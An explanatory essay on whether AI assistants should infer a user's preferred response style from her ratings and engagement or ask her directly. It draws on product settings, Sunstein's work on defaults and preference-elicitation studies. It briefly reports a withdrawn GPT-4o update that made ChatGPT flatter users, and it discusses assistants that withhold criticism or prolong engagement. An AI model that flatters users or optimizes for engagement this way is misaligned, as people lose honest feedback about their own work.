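# Inferring a user's preferred response style from behavior instead of asking

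## What a response style is and how an assistant settles on one

An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, is a program that answers requests in ordinary language. These assistants run on large language models, which learn to produce text by training on huge collections of it. An assistant can give the same facts in one line or two pages, with or without a joke, gently or harshly, and people differ a good deal in which they prefer.

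An assistant can ask a person what she prefers or infer it from her behavior, such as which replies she rates well, how often she comes back, and what she wrote in earlier conversations. Inference spares people a settings menu they may never open. But because the person hasn't stated a preference, neither she nor the company has anything to check the inference against.

### Length, format, warmth and candor

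Response style is how an assistant delivers an answer, as distinct from the facts and judgments in it. It covers length, format (paragraphs or bullet lists, headings, emoji), formality, warmth (how friendly and sympathetic the wording is) and candor (how plainly the assistant states faults, doubts and disagreement). OpenAI calls roughly the same thing "personality" on its help pages, and tells users that changing it does not change ChatGPT's abilities or safety rules.

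The term covers the assistant's answers to the user, not text it writes on her behalf. If she asks for an email or a résumé, OpenAI has ChatGPT follow her instructions and the context, whatever personality she has selected. A separate feature, Writing Style, learns from her email, messages and files to imitate her voice in such drafts, according to Mynavi News in *ChatGPT Work、GmailやSlackから「自分らしい文章」を学習する新機能* (2026). How a person writes to her colleagues is weak evidence of how she wants an assistant to write to her.

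The dimensions of style can vary somewhat independently. *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's help article on the finer style controls, gives several example answers to the same request for job-interview tips. The warmer one opens with "You've got this" and suggests a few strong stories and practice out loud. The less warm one recommends company research, practiced responses and relevant examples in a flat, impersonal tone. OpenAI says it intends the lower warmth setting to leave length and completeness unchanged.

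Mistakes about length and format are mostly inconvenient, while mistakes about warmth and candor can change what people learn about their own work or plans. Someone who wanted a paragraph and gets a table can see what is wrong and ask again. Someone who shares a flawed business plan and gets a kind, vague reply may not find out about the flaw, because they can't see that the assistant left the criticism out. This is an argument, not a measured effect, and the two kinds of mistake overlap, since a short enough answer will also leave out warnings.

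Changing an assistant's style can sometimes change its judgment too. OpenAI publishes sample answers for each of ChatGPT's preset personalities, including answers to whether a raccoon could learn to use a tennis racket. The default answer begins "Technically… maybe" and goes on to mention the animal's dexterous paws, while the Candid answer begins "Short answer: not really". Another sample user asks whether it is overthinking to worry about a message that has gone an hour without a reply. The default answer opens by calling the worry normal, while the Professional answer opens with a yes. These are only the first lines of replies to trivial questions, and the full answers would presumably agree on most of the facts about raccoons. But the difference between "maybe" and "not really" would matter to a writer who wanted an assessment of a draft novel.

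Maya, an invented user, shares her drafts with an assistant most days. She often gives warm replies a thumbs-up, a deliberate rating of one reply that does not record what she liked about it. Nobody has asked her how she wants the assistant to respond, but if somebody did, she would say she wants blunt criticism. Anyone who looked only at her behavior would think she was satisfied with a warm assistant, and they might be right that she enjoys the warmth.

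### Four routes to a style

The most direct way to set an assistant's response style is through a setting or a written instruction. The user picks a preset from a menu, or writes something like "be brief and skip the compliments" in a box whose contents go to the model with every later request. Either choice stays in force until the user changes it. Developers who build products on OpenAI's models also write such instructions, and OpenAI's *Shaping your agent's personality* advises them to do so to control tone, level of detail and verbosity. In that case, the person reading the answers didn't write the instruction and may not know it exists.

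A user can also set the style with a request in the chat, such as "shorter, please" or "tell me what's wrong with this", though the request usually applies only to that conversation. Menu settings, written instructions and requests in the chat are all explicit choices, because the user sets or states the style herself.

A system can use inference to adapt its style to one user. It may treat a rephrased request, an edit or continued use as evidence of what she likes, and behavior used this way is called an implicit signal. It may keep a memory profile, a stored summary of the user that is drawn from past conversations and given to the model with later requests. It may also respond to cues in the current exchange, for example by giving clipped answers to somebody who types in clipped half-sentences. The result is an inferred preference, which is the system's conclusion that she wants a certain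 style even though she hasn't said so.

Population-level training changes the model for all users, including those who never rate anything. Paid raters and ordinary users pressing a thumbs button rate or compare answers, and the company adjusts the model to make answers like the well-rated ones more likely. This training does much to shape the default style, which is the one a user gets without choosing. Mistakes in the training can also reach all users, as in April 2025, when OpenAI had to withdraw a GPT-4o update that had made ChatGPT flatter people.

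In practice, the routes to a response style influence one another. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, the help page for the box where users write standing instructions, includes a notice that the company also uses information from those instructions to improve its models, for example by teaching them to adapt "without overdoing it". Unless users opt out, their settings make a small contribution to training the models everyone uses.

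The routes can also conflict. Suppose a ChatGPT user has selected the Friendly preset, but a saved memory records that she likes serious, professional replies. OpenAI warns that the memory may override the preset or tone it down. If she told ChatGPT to remember this, one of her explicit choices would be overriding another. But ChatGPT now updates its memories automatically, so it may have inferred the preference, in which case an inference would be overriding her explicit choice, and the replies would look the same to her.

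Maya hasn't explicitly chosen a style, so the assistant responds to her drafts in its default style, adjusted by whatever the system has inferred. In a product that adapts to individuals, her ratings and daily visits are evidence for giving her warmer responses. Her ratings are also pooled with other people's, which pushes responses for everyone very slightly toward more warmth.

### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini offer in late 2026

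ChatGPT has the most elaborate style menu. When OpenAI released *GPT‑5.1* (2025) on 12 November 2025, it renamed four presets (Listener became Friendly, Robot became Efficient, Cynic became Cynical and Nerd became Nerdy), added Professional, Candid and Quirky, and kept Default. It also began letting a limited number of users try separate controls for concision, warmth, ease of scanning and emoji. The set of controls had changed by their general release on 19 December. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025) lists warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emoji.

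Neither set has a separate control for candor. A user who turns warmth down gets a more neutral tone, but not necessarily more criticism. To get criticism, she has to write an instruction or pick the Candid preset, which OpenAI recommends for drafts and plans "where sugarcoating would get in the way". OpenAI describes that preset as direct and encouraging, so a reply can be both warm and candid. Maya could get one that is kind to her while harshly criticizing her second paragraph.

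Another feature of the November release bears most directly on the choice between asking and inferring. When ChatGPT detected that a user was asking for a particular tone or style, it could offer in the conversation to update her settings to match. The system infers the preference and the user confirms it. The builder gives up little by asking this way, because the question comes up only when there is already some evidence for the answer. It would not help Maya, who has never asked for a tone and so never triggers the offer. It is unclear whether ChatGPT still makes these offers, because in September 2026 OpenAI's help article on the controls described only manual changes.

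An explicit choice of style is not always permanent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record that on 17 March the company retired the Nerdy preset and moved everyone who had selected it to the default. The default and six presets remain. In July, OpenAI raised the limit on custom instructions for paying users from 1,500 characters to 5,000. It plans to merge ChatGPT's Chat and Work modes in December 2026, which may disrupt users' chosen styles more. The headline of TechRadar's *'Every bit of personality I worked hard to craft is completely gone'* comes from an early user's complaint on Reddit. A few such complaints do not show how common the problem is, but they do show that a stored style is an instruction to a particular model in a particular product, and the company can change both.

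ChatGPT's default style has also changed. GPT‑5.1 made it warmer and more conversational. Between March and June 2026, OpenAI announced at least five further changes to how its most-used model talks or lays out its answers, including less teasing phrasing at the end of replies, fewer gratuitous emoji, and fewer long or bullet-heavy responses. It said the first of these releases, on 3 March, directly reflected user feedback on things like tone, but didn't describe the feedback or how it was incorporated into the model. Users who never change the settings therefore still get a style shaped partly by other people's feedback.

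Anthropic, by contrast, is removing Claude's styles menu, along with the Concise, Explanatory and Formal presets, according to its *Styles are moving to skills*. Styles that users wrote themselves become "skills", which are saved instructions that a user calls up with a typed command. These skills are initially switched off, so users have to enable them. Users can instead describe the responses they want in plain language. Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features* describes one set of instructions that applies to every conversation on the account and another that applies only within a project, a workspace for related chats. A writer could ask for blunt criticism in the project that holds her manuscript without changing how Claude responds in her other conversations.

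Gemini users can save a preference in the settings or tell the assistant in a chat to remember it, though the examples in Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* are mostly facts about the person, such as not owning a car. Google now groups these functions under Personal Intelligence, where people choose which Google apps to connect, manage the use of past chats and write their own instructions. Google's office programs use a separate set of instructions, which can include a preferred tone, according to *Customize Gemini in Workspace's responses with your instructions*. The two sets do not sync, so a user who wants plain language in both places has to ask for it twice. Inference took less effort from users because Google turned on personalization from past chats by default when it introduced the setting in August 2025, according to *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new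 personalization features*.

### OpenAI's reasons for combining choice with adaptation

Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, explained the November 2025 changes in an essay, *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*. She argued that no single personality could suit all of the more than 800 million people using ChatGPT. Some users want direct, neutral answers, others want empathy, and most want each at different times. In her account, they want one assistant that adjusts to the occasion, with more empathy in a conversation about health and more directness in a search, rather than a set of characters to switch between.

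This supports adaptation, because no single menu setting can suit both conversations. Simo defends keeping the menu by citing OpenAI's research, which found that many people prefer a few guided options to a long list of settings, while heavy users want finer control, which custom instructions give them. She conceded that eight personalities do not cover human diversity. She added that what ChatGPT remembers is closely linked to how people experience its personality, and that some users are uncomfortable enough with memory to turn it off and delete every chat. The essay gives no figures from this research, so readers have to trust OpenAI's account of the findings.

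Simo also set a limit on personalization, writing that AI has to balance what people say they want in the moment against what they actually want from it over time. If she could edit her husband's traits, she wrote, she might be tempted to make him always agree with her, which would plainly be a bad idea. She thought AI should both adapt to us and challenge us, as the best people in our lives do, and said OpenAI was still debating where to draw the line. A reader who commented under the essay rejected the comparison with human relationships. The reader wanted consistency from tools and pushback from people, and objected that pushback from a model can become paternalism when someone is trying to get something done. Both have a point, and the assistant has to find out which one applies to the user and task at hand.

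Maya does not fit Simo's distinction neatly. It casts doubt on what people say, on the assumption that their words express what they want in the moment. Maya's thumbs ratings show what she wants in the moment, but if someone asked her, she would say what she wants over time. A company that used the distinction to justify trusting behavior over statements would therefore get her wrong. If it instead used the distinction to justify discounting her ratings, it would need a reason to do so, and the obvious way to find one is to ask her.

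## When to ask, when to infer and when to keep a default

An assistant has to answer in some style, so a company that neither asks a user nor adapts to her has still chosen a style for her. Pension funds, insurers and browser makers must also decide what happens to customers who do nothing. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2012), in *Impersonal Default Rules vs. Active Choices vs. Personalized Default Rules*, compared three ways to do this. An impersonal default gives everyone the same setting unless they change it. Active choosing makes each person decide. A personalized default gives each person a setting based on what the institution knows about her, and she can change that too.

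### Sunstein's three options, applied to style

Sunstein weighs the time and effort of deciding against the harm of ending up with the wrong thing. An impersonal default spares people the decision. He prefers it when the subject is confusing, people would rather not choose, and roughly the same setting suits everybody.

Defaults matter because most people keep them. Two German communities enrolled residents in green energy automatically, and well over 90 percent of residents used it, compared with about 1 percent in other German towns. Sunstein attributes this partly to inertia, since people put off changing a setting. They may also take the default as a recommendation from someone who knows better, and they feel any departure from it as a loss. The same could be true of response style. A user may never open the settings menu, may assume that the company picked the most sensible style, and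 may miss the warmth of her usual assistant if a neutral one replaces it.

People abandon a default when they clearly want something else. About 80 percent of American women change their names when they marry, although the legal default is to keep them. In a British savings plan with an unusually high default contribution of 12 percent of pay, only about a quarter of employees were still at that rate after a year. A default for response length is probably closer to these cases than to green energy. But missing criticism is harder to notice than an overlong answer, so a bad default for candor could last for years.

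Sunstein would choose the default that most people would pick if they were adequately informed, adjusted for how much they care. If 55 percent slightly prefer one option and 45 percent strongly prefer the other, he thinks the second is probably the better default. The same reasoning could support a fairly candid default even if most users slightly prefer gentler replies, provided the rest badly need the criticism. He also suggests looking at how many people opt out of each possible default. That test works poorly for candor, because users who don't know what criticism they are missing have no reason to opt out.

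Active choosing overcomes inertia and works well when people's preferences differ. It also protects people from an institution that is ill-informed or self-interested, and they may learn something by choosing. But it takes up their time, and in an unfamiliar area they may choose badly. Most people buying a phone don't want to choose every setting at the shop. Some would rather not choose at all, and in another paper Sunstein calls insisting that they do "choice-requiring paternalism". He sees considerable appeal in "simplified active choosing", which asks people but lets them decline and take the default. In an assistant, this would be a question with a skip button that keeps the default style.

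Personalized defaults are meant to suit each person without requiring them to choose. Sunstein compares them to spouses and friends ordering for each other at a restaurant, though he admits in a footnote that people often misjudge what those close to them like. In a draft, he claimed that personalized defaults offer "almost all" of the advantages of active choosing, if people can trust whoever sets them. He changed this to "most (not all)" in the abstract of the published version, *Deciding by Default*.

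An assistant has no record from which to personalize its style for a new user, and collecting one may intrude on her privacy. She also learns nothing about her own preferences from a setting she never considered. Defaults based on past choices also tend to repeat those choices. New Rambler Review's *Affording Choice*, a review of Sunstein's later book on the subject, argues that he worries too much about this, since a designer could build some variety into the default. An assistant could occasionally give Maya a blunter reply to see how she reacts, but she might find it inconsistent.

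The condition about trust is harder to meet. A company that earns more when people keep coming back has a reason to choose whatever style brings them back, and Sunstein warns that self-interested institutions may use personalized defaults in this way. A user who can't tell whether the company is doing this is in a weak position to opt out.

### Which theory of well-being the style serves

Even an entirely trustworthy company would have to decide which style is right for someone, and philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well. Hedonism holds that a life goes better the more pleasure and the less suffering it contains. Desire theories hold that it goes better the more the person gets what she wants, and some versions count only what she would want if well informed. Objective-list theories hold that certain things, such as knowledge, achievement and friendship, are good for people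 whether or not they want or enjoy them.

An assistant that optimizes for momentary satisfaction is applying a crude hedonism, since a hedonist would also count the pleasure Maya might get next year from a better novel. Optimizing for her stated goals is closest to a desire theory, and optimizing for her growth as a writer is closest to an objective list theory. She rates warm feedback higher, but blunt criticism would better serve her stated goal. An assistant concerned with her growth might hold back its corrections and make her find the weak paragraph herself, which she has never asked for and might hate.

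Asking Maya looks fairer because the company doesn't have to settle the dispute over what well-being is on behalf of millions of people. Sunstein recommends choosing defaults through incompletely theorized agreements, since people who care most about efficiency, welfare, autonomy or fairness can often accept the same default for different reasons. Asking could win the same kind of support. A hedonist can treat Maya's answer as evidence of what she enjoys, a desire theorist can treat it as more or less what matters, and an objective-list theorist can count running one's own life as one of the goods.

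But asking isn't neutral between theories of well-being. A hedonist might point out that people predict their own enjoyment badly, and that a good observer could do better. An objective-list theorist might object that some people will ask for flattery and get it. The wording of the question also favors one theory or another. Maya might answer "Which reply do you like more?" differently from "Which reply would help you more with this draft?", because the first is about a feeling and the second is about a goal. Still, she can see the question and object to it, which she can't do with a score that a company optimizes in the background.

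### What can go wrong with a question

If Maya came to have a chapter read, a question about how she takes criticism interrupts her. Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, treated this kind of interruption as a disadvantage to be calculated in his *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His example was a program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. It estimated how likely the user was to want help, then compared the expected benefit of acting, asking first and leaving the user alone. Asking was best when the program had a reasonable guess but not one good enough to act on.

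A user may not know what she wants, or may say one thing and do another. Sunstein notes that few people choose green energy, although many say in surveys that they would. He suggests that green energy may be hard to find and select, or that surveys produce somewhat artificial answers. Similarly, a writer who says she wants blunt criticism may stop sharing drafts after a week of it. A user may also not know what the style labels mean. "Very warm" means warmer than the assistant is with other people, and she hasn't seen how it talks to them.

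The way a question is framed may also shape the answer. Sunstein describes an experiment in which researchers asked people whether they would get a flu shot. More said yes when they had to tick either "I will" or "I will not" than when they had only one box to tick if they wanted the shot. The share was highest when the wording linked the shot to saving $50 and avoiding illness, and refusal to losing both benefits. In Sunstein's own experiment, law students would give up a median of $6,000 in salary to gain two extra weeks of vacation, but wanted $13,000 to give up the same two weeks if the law had already granted them. By analogy, "Would you like more criticism?" and "Would you give up some encouragement?" may get different answers from the same writer.

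Neutral wording and sample replies can reduce the last two problems, but samples lengthen the interruption because they take longer to read than a label.

### Calculating whether a question is worth it

Sunstein (2017), in *Default Rules Are Better Than Active Choosing (Often)*, says that the choice between asking and using a default depends on a form of cost–benefit analysis. For a single question, the calculation is short:

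*value of asking = expected value with the answer − expected value without it − cost of the question*

Expected value here means the average result, with each possibility weighted by its probability. Suppose the system estimates a 0.4 probability that Maya wants bluntness and a 0.6 probability that she wants warmth. The right style is worth 10 points to her, the wrong one is worth 0, and asking her a question subtracts 1. Without asking, the system should stay warm, which is worth 6 points on average. If it asks and she answers correctly, the result is worth 9 points, 3 more than the average without asking.

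Suppose her answer matches what she really wants only 80 percent of the time. Asking then yields 8 minus 1, or 7, which is still better than 6. At 70 percent, asking yields 6, so it has no advantage. Below 60 percent, her answer is less reliable than the system's original guess, so the system would do best to ignore it and should not have asked.

For answer length, however, guessing can be better than asking. If the system is 90 percent sure that the user wants short answers, and a correct choice is worth only 2 points, guessing yields an expected 1.8 points. Asking yields 1 point, because the question itself subtracts 1 from the 2. The system should therefore give short answers and let the user object if the guess is wrong.

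A question interrupts the user once, while her answer can be useful for months. A reliable answer about length adds 0.2 points per conversation, which makes up for the interruption after five conversations. But if her answers about length are right only 80 percent of the time and the system's guess is right 90 percent of the time, the system should keep its guess even when her answer contradicts it, so asking is useless however many conversations follow. The benefit also adds up only if her preference lasts, and a writer who wants bluntness while revising may want something else the night before her deadline.

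The calculation depends heavily on its inputs. Suppose the system gives too much weight to Maya's thumbs ratings and estimates the chance that she wants bluntness at 0.05 instead of 0.4. Staying warm then has an expected score of 9.5 points and asking has 9, so the system never asks the question that would have corrected its estimate.

The points matter as much as the probabilities. Giving both mistakes a score of 0 treats an unwanted compliment as no worse than an unwanted criticism. If a warm reply loses 10 points when Maya needed criticism, because she sends a weak manuscript to an agent, staying warm is worth only 2 points on average and being blunt is worth 4, even though she more likely wants warmth. A reliable answer is still worth 9, so asking becomes more valuable. The formula doesn't determine whether that manuscript should count for 10 points, or whether her enjoyment of the compliment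 should count at all. Theories of well-being disagree on both questions.

### Experiments on setting, calibrating and learning

*Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared letting users set their preferences with learning those preferences from them. Fourteen people each used four chatbots for everyday planning tasks involving gifts, a trip to Paris, restaurants and recipes. One chatbot had a slider, running for example from budget to luxury. Another showed users pairs of sample answers for two or three rounds and inferred the setting from their choices. A third learned from what users typed. When a classifier detected dissatisfaction in a message, the program moved the setting in the direction the user seemed to want. The fourth had no setting and only responded to requests.

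Participants had rated their own preferences before starting. The slider and the calibrated setting each matched the direction of those ratings 86 percent of the time, while the learned setting did so 57 percent of the time, not much better than chance. On a scale from −100 to 100, the average error was 27.8 for the slider, 41.4 for calibration and 50.1 for learning.

Even so, five participants liked the learning chatbot best, while six preferred the slider and three preferred calibration. One said that learning from the conversation felt "more flowy and natural". Another disliked feeling judged when the system attributed to her a preference she hadn't meant to express. Calibration reminded one person of an eye test, in which the optician keeps asking whether A or B is clearer, but another felt it was "doubling my effort". So being asked bothers some people more than others, and some will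 accept a less accurate system if it doesn't question them.

This was a small study of what the chatbots recommended rather than how they phrased it. The learning method was a proof of concept, and a better classifier might well have narrowed the gap. The comparison also favors asking, because the researchers scored every chatbot against what people had said about themselves, and many participants noticed that their preferences during a task differed from those ratings. The learning method would also work less well for Maya, because it adjusts mainly when a user sounds dissatisfied and she sounds pleased.

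Paired comparisons are a way of asking that doesn't require people to describe what they want. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, built a method called PReF on them. It assumes that people's tastes are different mixtures of the same ingredients. If *x* is a request and *y* an answer, the score that user *i* would give the answer is

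*rᵢ(x, y) = λᵢ¹φ¹(x, y) + λᵢ²φ²(x, y) + … + λᵢᴶφᴶ(x, y)*

Each *φ* is the answer's score on one ingredient, and each *λ* is the weight this user gives that ingredient. The greater the difference between two answers' scores, the more likely she is to choose the higher-scoring one. The system learns the ingredients beforehand from many people's choices, so for a new user it only has to estimate her weights. It always picks the comparison whose result it can least predict, so 10 to 20 comparisons are enough. In a test with real users, the personalized answers beat GPT-4o's default answers 67 percent of the time.

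People preferred the personalized answer more often than the 50 percent expected if personalization did nothing, though they still preferred the default answer a third of the time. The test measured which answer people preferred when they saw it, so it can't show whether the chosen style served them well later.

Aldo Pacchiano, one of the method's inventors, argues in Boston University's *Teaching AI to Personalize* that adjusting prompts puts too much burden on users. He suggests using PReF for customer-support bots, among other things, but a person may use such a bot only once. Twenty comparisons require reading 40 answers, and few people with a lost parcel would do that before getting help. If each comparison subtracts one point, even ten would cancel out what Maya gains from the right style in one conversation. The method makes more sense for people who will use the assistant for months,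 or when the comparisons come up in the course of their work.

It may also work less well for new users than for people whose choices helped to train it. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) compared several methods on a dataset of simulated preferences. Where users differed most, PReF scored 94.4 for users it had seen in training and 81.1 for new ones. A Bradley–Terry model, the usual way of fitting one score for everybody, reached 90.5 for new users, so on that dataset they would have been better off with no personalization than with PReF. The comparison should be tested independently, because it comes from researchers promoting a rival method, which scored 95.1 for new users.

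*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) tests a system that learns preferences during the task itself. Simulated students each asked a tutor 24 questions and, for every question, chose between two answers in different teaching styles. The researchers counted the shortfall in both answers against the system, so showing a poor answer to learn a preference hurt its score. Some shortfall was unavoidable, because even a system that knew a student perfectly would have to show a second-best answer alongside the best one. Their method learned from earlier students as well as the current one, which removed 44 to 48 percent of the avoidable shortfall from showing random pairs.

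### Experiments on asking in words

Language models can also ask ordinary questions, but there is evidence that they don't do it very well. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) gave 21 models problems in mathematics, science and social reasoning, each from a simulated user with hidden preferences about how the answer should be explained. One user might want plain language and reassurance, and another might want technical terms. The models could ask up to five questions before answering, and the simulated users answered truthfully but volunteered nothing. The researchers graded how well each answer fitted the user's preferences, giving more weight to those the user cared about most.

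A builder can't assume that asking a user one or two questions will do no harm. When models tried to personalize their answers, the result was a worse fit than a generic answer in 29.0 percent of cases. They asked only 1.42 questions on average, although the benefit of asking more didn't level off until around three to five. Having to personalize also lowered accuracy in mathematics by 3.5 percent, but raised it in social reasoning by 3.1 percent.

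Part of the difficulty is knowing what to ask about. When people judged which preferences were relevant to a sample of the problems, they agreed with one another only moderately. The same person may also want different things at different times. In one of the paper's examples, a student wants technical terms when she is revising for a medical exam and plain language when she is the patient. An assistant that asked her once and saved the answer would use the wrong style in one of these situations.

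The order of the questions matters too. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025), models recommended restaurants in Mumbai to a simulated traveler who avoided spicy food. GPT-4o-mini asked broad questions and learned this with its third, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct asked about Indian regions and festivals and took five questions to learn it. Across all the paper's tasks, which included summarizing texts to a user's taste, models succeeded between 32 and 98 percent of the time, and generally did worse when there were more preferences to find. The models tested were small even for 2025, and current ones may do much better.

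Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, trained a model to ask broad questions before specific ones. They took complete profiles of people's taste in films, removed the details one by one, starting with the most specific, and taught the model to ask the question that would restore each missing detail. The model therefore asked about genres before directors. A writing assistant might first ask Maya whether she is still revising the chapter or about to send it off. Her answer could make a question about tone unnecessary.

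Nearly all these users were simulated. A simulated user has a fixed preference, reports it honestly and never gets annoyed, so the experiments leave out most of what makes questions burdensome or unreliable. The experiments are better evidence about whether models can find a preference than about whether people would want them to try.

### Inferring first and confirming before saving

Asking and inferring can be combined. Bo and colleagues suggest that a mixture of learning, calibration and direct control may work best, though they didn't test one. For style, a sensible version would let the assistant infer freely within a conversation but have it get the user's agreement before applying the inferred style to later ones. A wrong inference usually does little harm within one conversation, but once saved it affects every later reply.

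ChatGPT's offer in November 2025 to update a user's settings followed much the same pattern, but only after the user had asked for a particular tone. It would be better to base the decision to ask on how useful the answer would be. The assistant would confirm a style that is about to persist when the stakes are high and the evidence is thin, which will be true of candor more often than of emoji. An overconfident system would skip the question, so a builder might have it ask everyone who regularly shares drafts, once, how candid they want it to be, whatever their ratings suggest. Averaged over a year of daily use, this would add almost no effort per conversation.

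The confirmation can easily become a leading question, so it needs careful wording. Sunstein describes how American banks responded to a 2010 rule that barred them from charging certain overdraft fees unless customers had signed up for overdraft coverage. One bank asked customers to choose "yes", to keep their account working the same, or "no", to change it and remove the coverage. Customers at many banks signed up in large numbers. "You seem to like encouraging feedback. Keep it?" also presents "yes" as keeping things the same, and Maya would probably say yes.

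It would be better for the assistant to show her two replies to a paragraph she has just written, one warm and one blunt, with the same facts and neither marked as the current setting. It could then ask which would help her more with her drafts, and save her choice for drafts only. She should be able to skip the question. If she does, the assistant can keep adapting within each conversation, but it shouldn't save her silence as a preference for warmth.

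## What ratings, engagement and edits reveal about preferred style

An assistant that adapts to a user without asking treats her behavior as evidence of what she wants. Economists call this reasoning revealed preference, as opposed to stated preference, which is what a person says she wants. If she could have had either of two things and took one, she presumably preferred it, but this inference depends on her having had a real choice. Pressing a thumbs button is at least deliberate, but a user may have a long conversation simply because she needed six tries to get a usable answer.

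### Thumbs ratings

A thumbs rating doesn't show what the user liked or disliked about a reply, and most replies get no rating. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined logs from a coding assistant that Google's developers use at work. Over nine weeks, 372 developers sent about 36,000 messages and rated about 200 of the replies, or 0.6 percent, which is roughly one rating per developer every four months. The paper attributes the low rate to a lack of motivation to stop working and rate something. The people who do rate may be unusually conscientious, or may have just had an unusually good or bad reply. A company has more evidence about users who rate often, and their tastes count for more when it pools ratings to train a model.

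To see how much her ratings should count, suppose a system again puts the probability that Maya wants encouragement at 0.60, and the probability that she wants blunt criticism at 0.40. Suppose too that users who want encouragement give a thumbs-up to 10 percent of warm replies, while users who want criticism do so for 7 percent. These rates are invented. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new estimate after one thumbs-up:

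*(0.60 × 0.10) ÷ (0.60 × 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.07) = 0.060 ÷ 0.088 ≈ 0.68*

Each further thumbs-up multiplies the odds that she wants encouragement by 10/7. After ten, the odds have risen from 1.5:1 to about 53:1, a probability of 0.98.

This calculation assumes that the ten ratings are independent. If Maya gave them all in one afternoon when she was in a good mood, they may provide little more evidence than a single rating. The calculation also leaves out the replies she didn't rate. If she gave a thumbs-up to ten of a hundred warm replies, the other ninety are weak evidence that she wants criticism, and including them lowers the probability to 0.74.

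The 7 percent is a bigger problem, because people who want criticism may enjoy praise as much as anyone else when they get it. If they also give a thumbs-up to 10 percent of warm replies, each rating multiplies the odds by 1, and the probability stays at 0.60 however many ratings the system collects. The system's confidence therefore comes from an assumption about why people rate, which more ratings can't test. A builder could test it by asking a sample of users what they want and comparing how often each group gives warm replies a thumbs-up.

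At 0.98, the system would also be too confident to ask Maya, who would have told it that it was wrong.

### Side-by-side choices

A product can also show two answers and let the user pick one. This choice is easier to interpret than a thumbs-up because the company knows which answer the user passed over. A user can give a warm reply a thumbs-up without having seen a blunt one. The company decides how often to offer these choices.

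When a user chooses between two answers, they usually differ in more than style. The user may pick the longer answer because it includes one extra fact, and a system trained only on her choice might infer that she prefers long answers. Developers can avoid this by keeping the facts the same and varying one feature at a time, but they then have to write answers for the comparison.

The people who make such choices may also be unusual. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and rank their answers. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) point out in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that visitors go there to evaluate models, and that their conversations are shorter than everyday ones and contain more odd or ill-defined tasks. Someone testing a chatbot for fun may enjoy a joke that would irritate her when she is working to a deadline.

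### Engagement and the bowl of chips

Session length and return visits take no extra effort from users, and a company can record them for everyone. Social media companies have long relied on such behavior to decide what to show people. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) that this behavior can mislead even a company that only wants its users to be happy. They describe a party guest who has eaten most of a bowl of potato chips almost without noticing. The host might conclude that she loves chips and refill the bowl, when she is hoping he will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been fine.

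In their model, a user has an impulsive self and a considered self, and only the considered self's preferences count as what she really wants. She looks at posts or videos one after another. Each useful item is worth *v* on average to her considered self, and viewing any item, useful or not, means giving up *W*, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each useful item, she has a use for another with probability *q*. Each item also has a probability *p* of triggering her impulsive self, in which case she goes on to the next one without deciding to. Otherwise her considered self decides whether to continue, taking into account the time she may waste later.

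If the visit is worth making at all, it follows that the average session contains this many items:

*1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)*

The first term counts the useful items, and the second counts those she looks at after she has had enough. Her average benefit is the value of the useful items minus the cost of all of them:

*v/(1 − q) − W × [1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)]*

Suppose *v* is 2, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8. With no impulsive self, she looks at 5 items and gains 5 points. If *p* rises to 0.8, she looks at 9 items and gains only 1 point. At 0.9 she would look at 14 and lose 4 points, so her considered self foresees this and doesn't visit. If a company gradually made its content harder to put down, a user's sessions would therefore lengthen until she suddenly quit, a pattern Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going cold turkey.

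But longer sessions can also be good for her. If the company instead offered more useful items, raising *q* to 0.9 with no impulsive pull, she would look at 10 items and gain 10 points. In the logs, that session would look almost the same as the 9-item session in which she gained 1 point.

This argument is theoretical and assumes that a person's considered self is the judge of what is good for them. A hedonist might count the pleasure of eating the chips. Still, the argument shows that better motives alone would not fix a company's inferences.

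### What Twitter users engaged with and what they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared engagement with stated preferences among 806 users of Twitter (now X). For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then viewed all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

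Overall, users rated the engagement-ranked tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher than the recent ones, a very small difference. They rated the political tweets that the ranking selected 0.18 standard deviations lower, and those tweets were 0.75 standard deviations angrier. Twitter's experiments had found that engagement-based ranking made people spend more time on the site, so people were spending extra time on a selection they hardly preferred.

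In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues also ranked the same tweets by what participants said they wanted. The resulting selection was less angry, but it contained fewer tweets from the other political side, and hostility toward that side stayed about the same. The analysis had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, so it can't show what a full feed ranked this way would look like. Still, it is a reason not to assume that stated preferences are wiser. A writer who says she wants gentle feedback may likewise be asking to avoid something that would help her.

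### From feeds to conversations

Some of this applies to assistants. Maya may enjoy a compliment on impulse but, on reflection, want to know what is wrong with the chapter. Ending a reply with an offer to do one more thing could also keep her chatting after she has had enough, as autoplay keeps people watching videos. But neither study tested conversation, and a kind reply may be much easier to resist than a feed.

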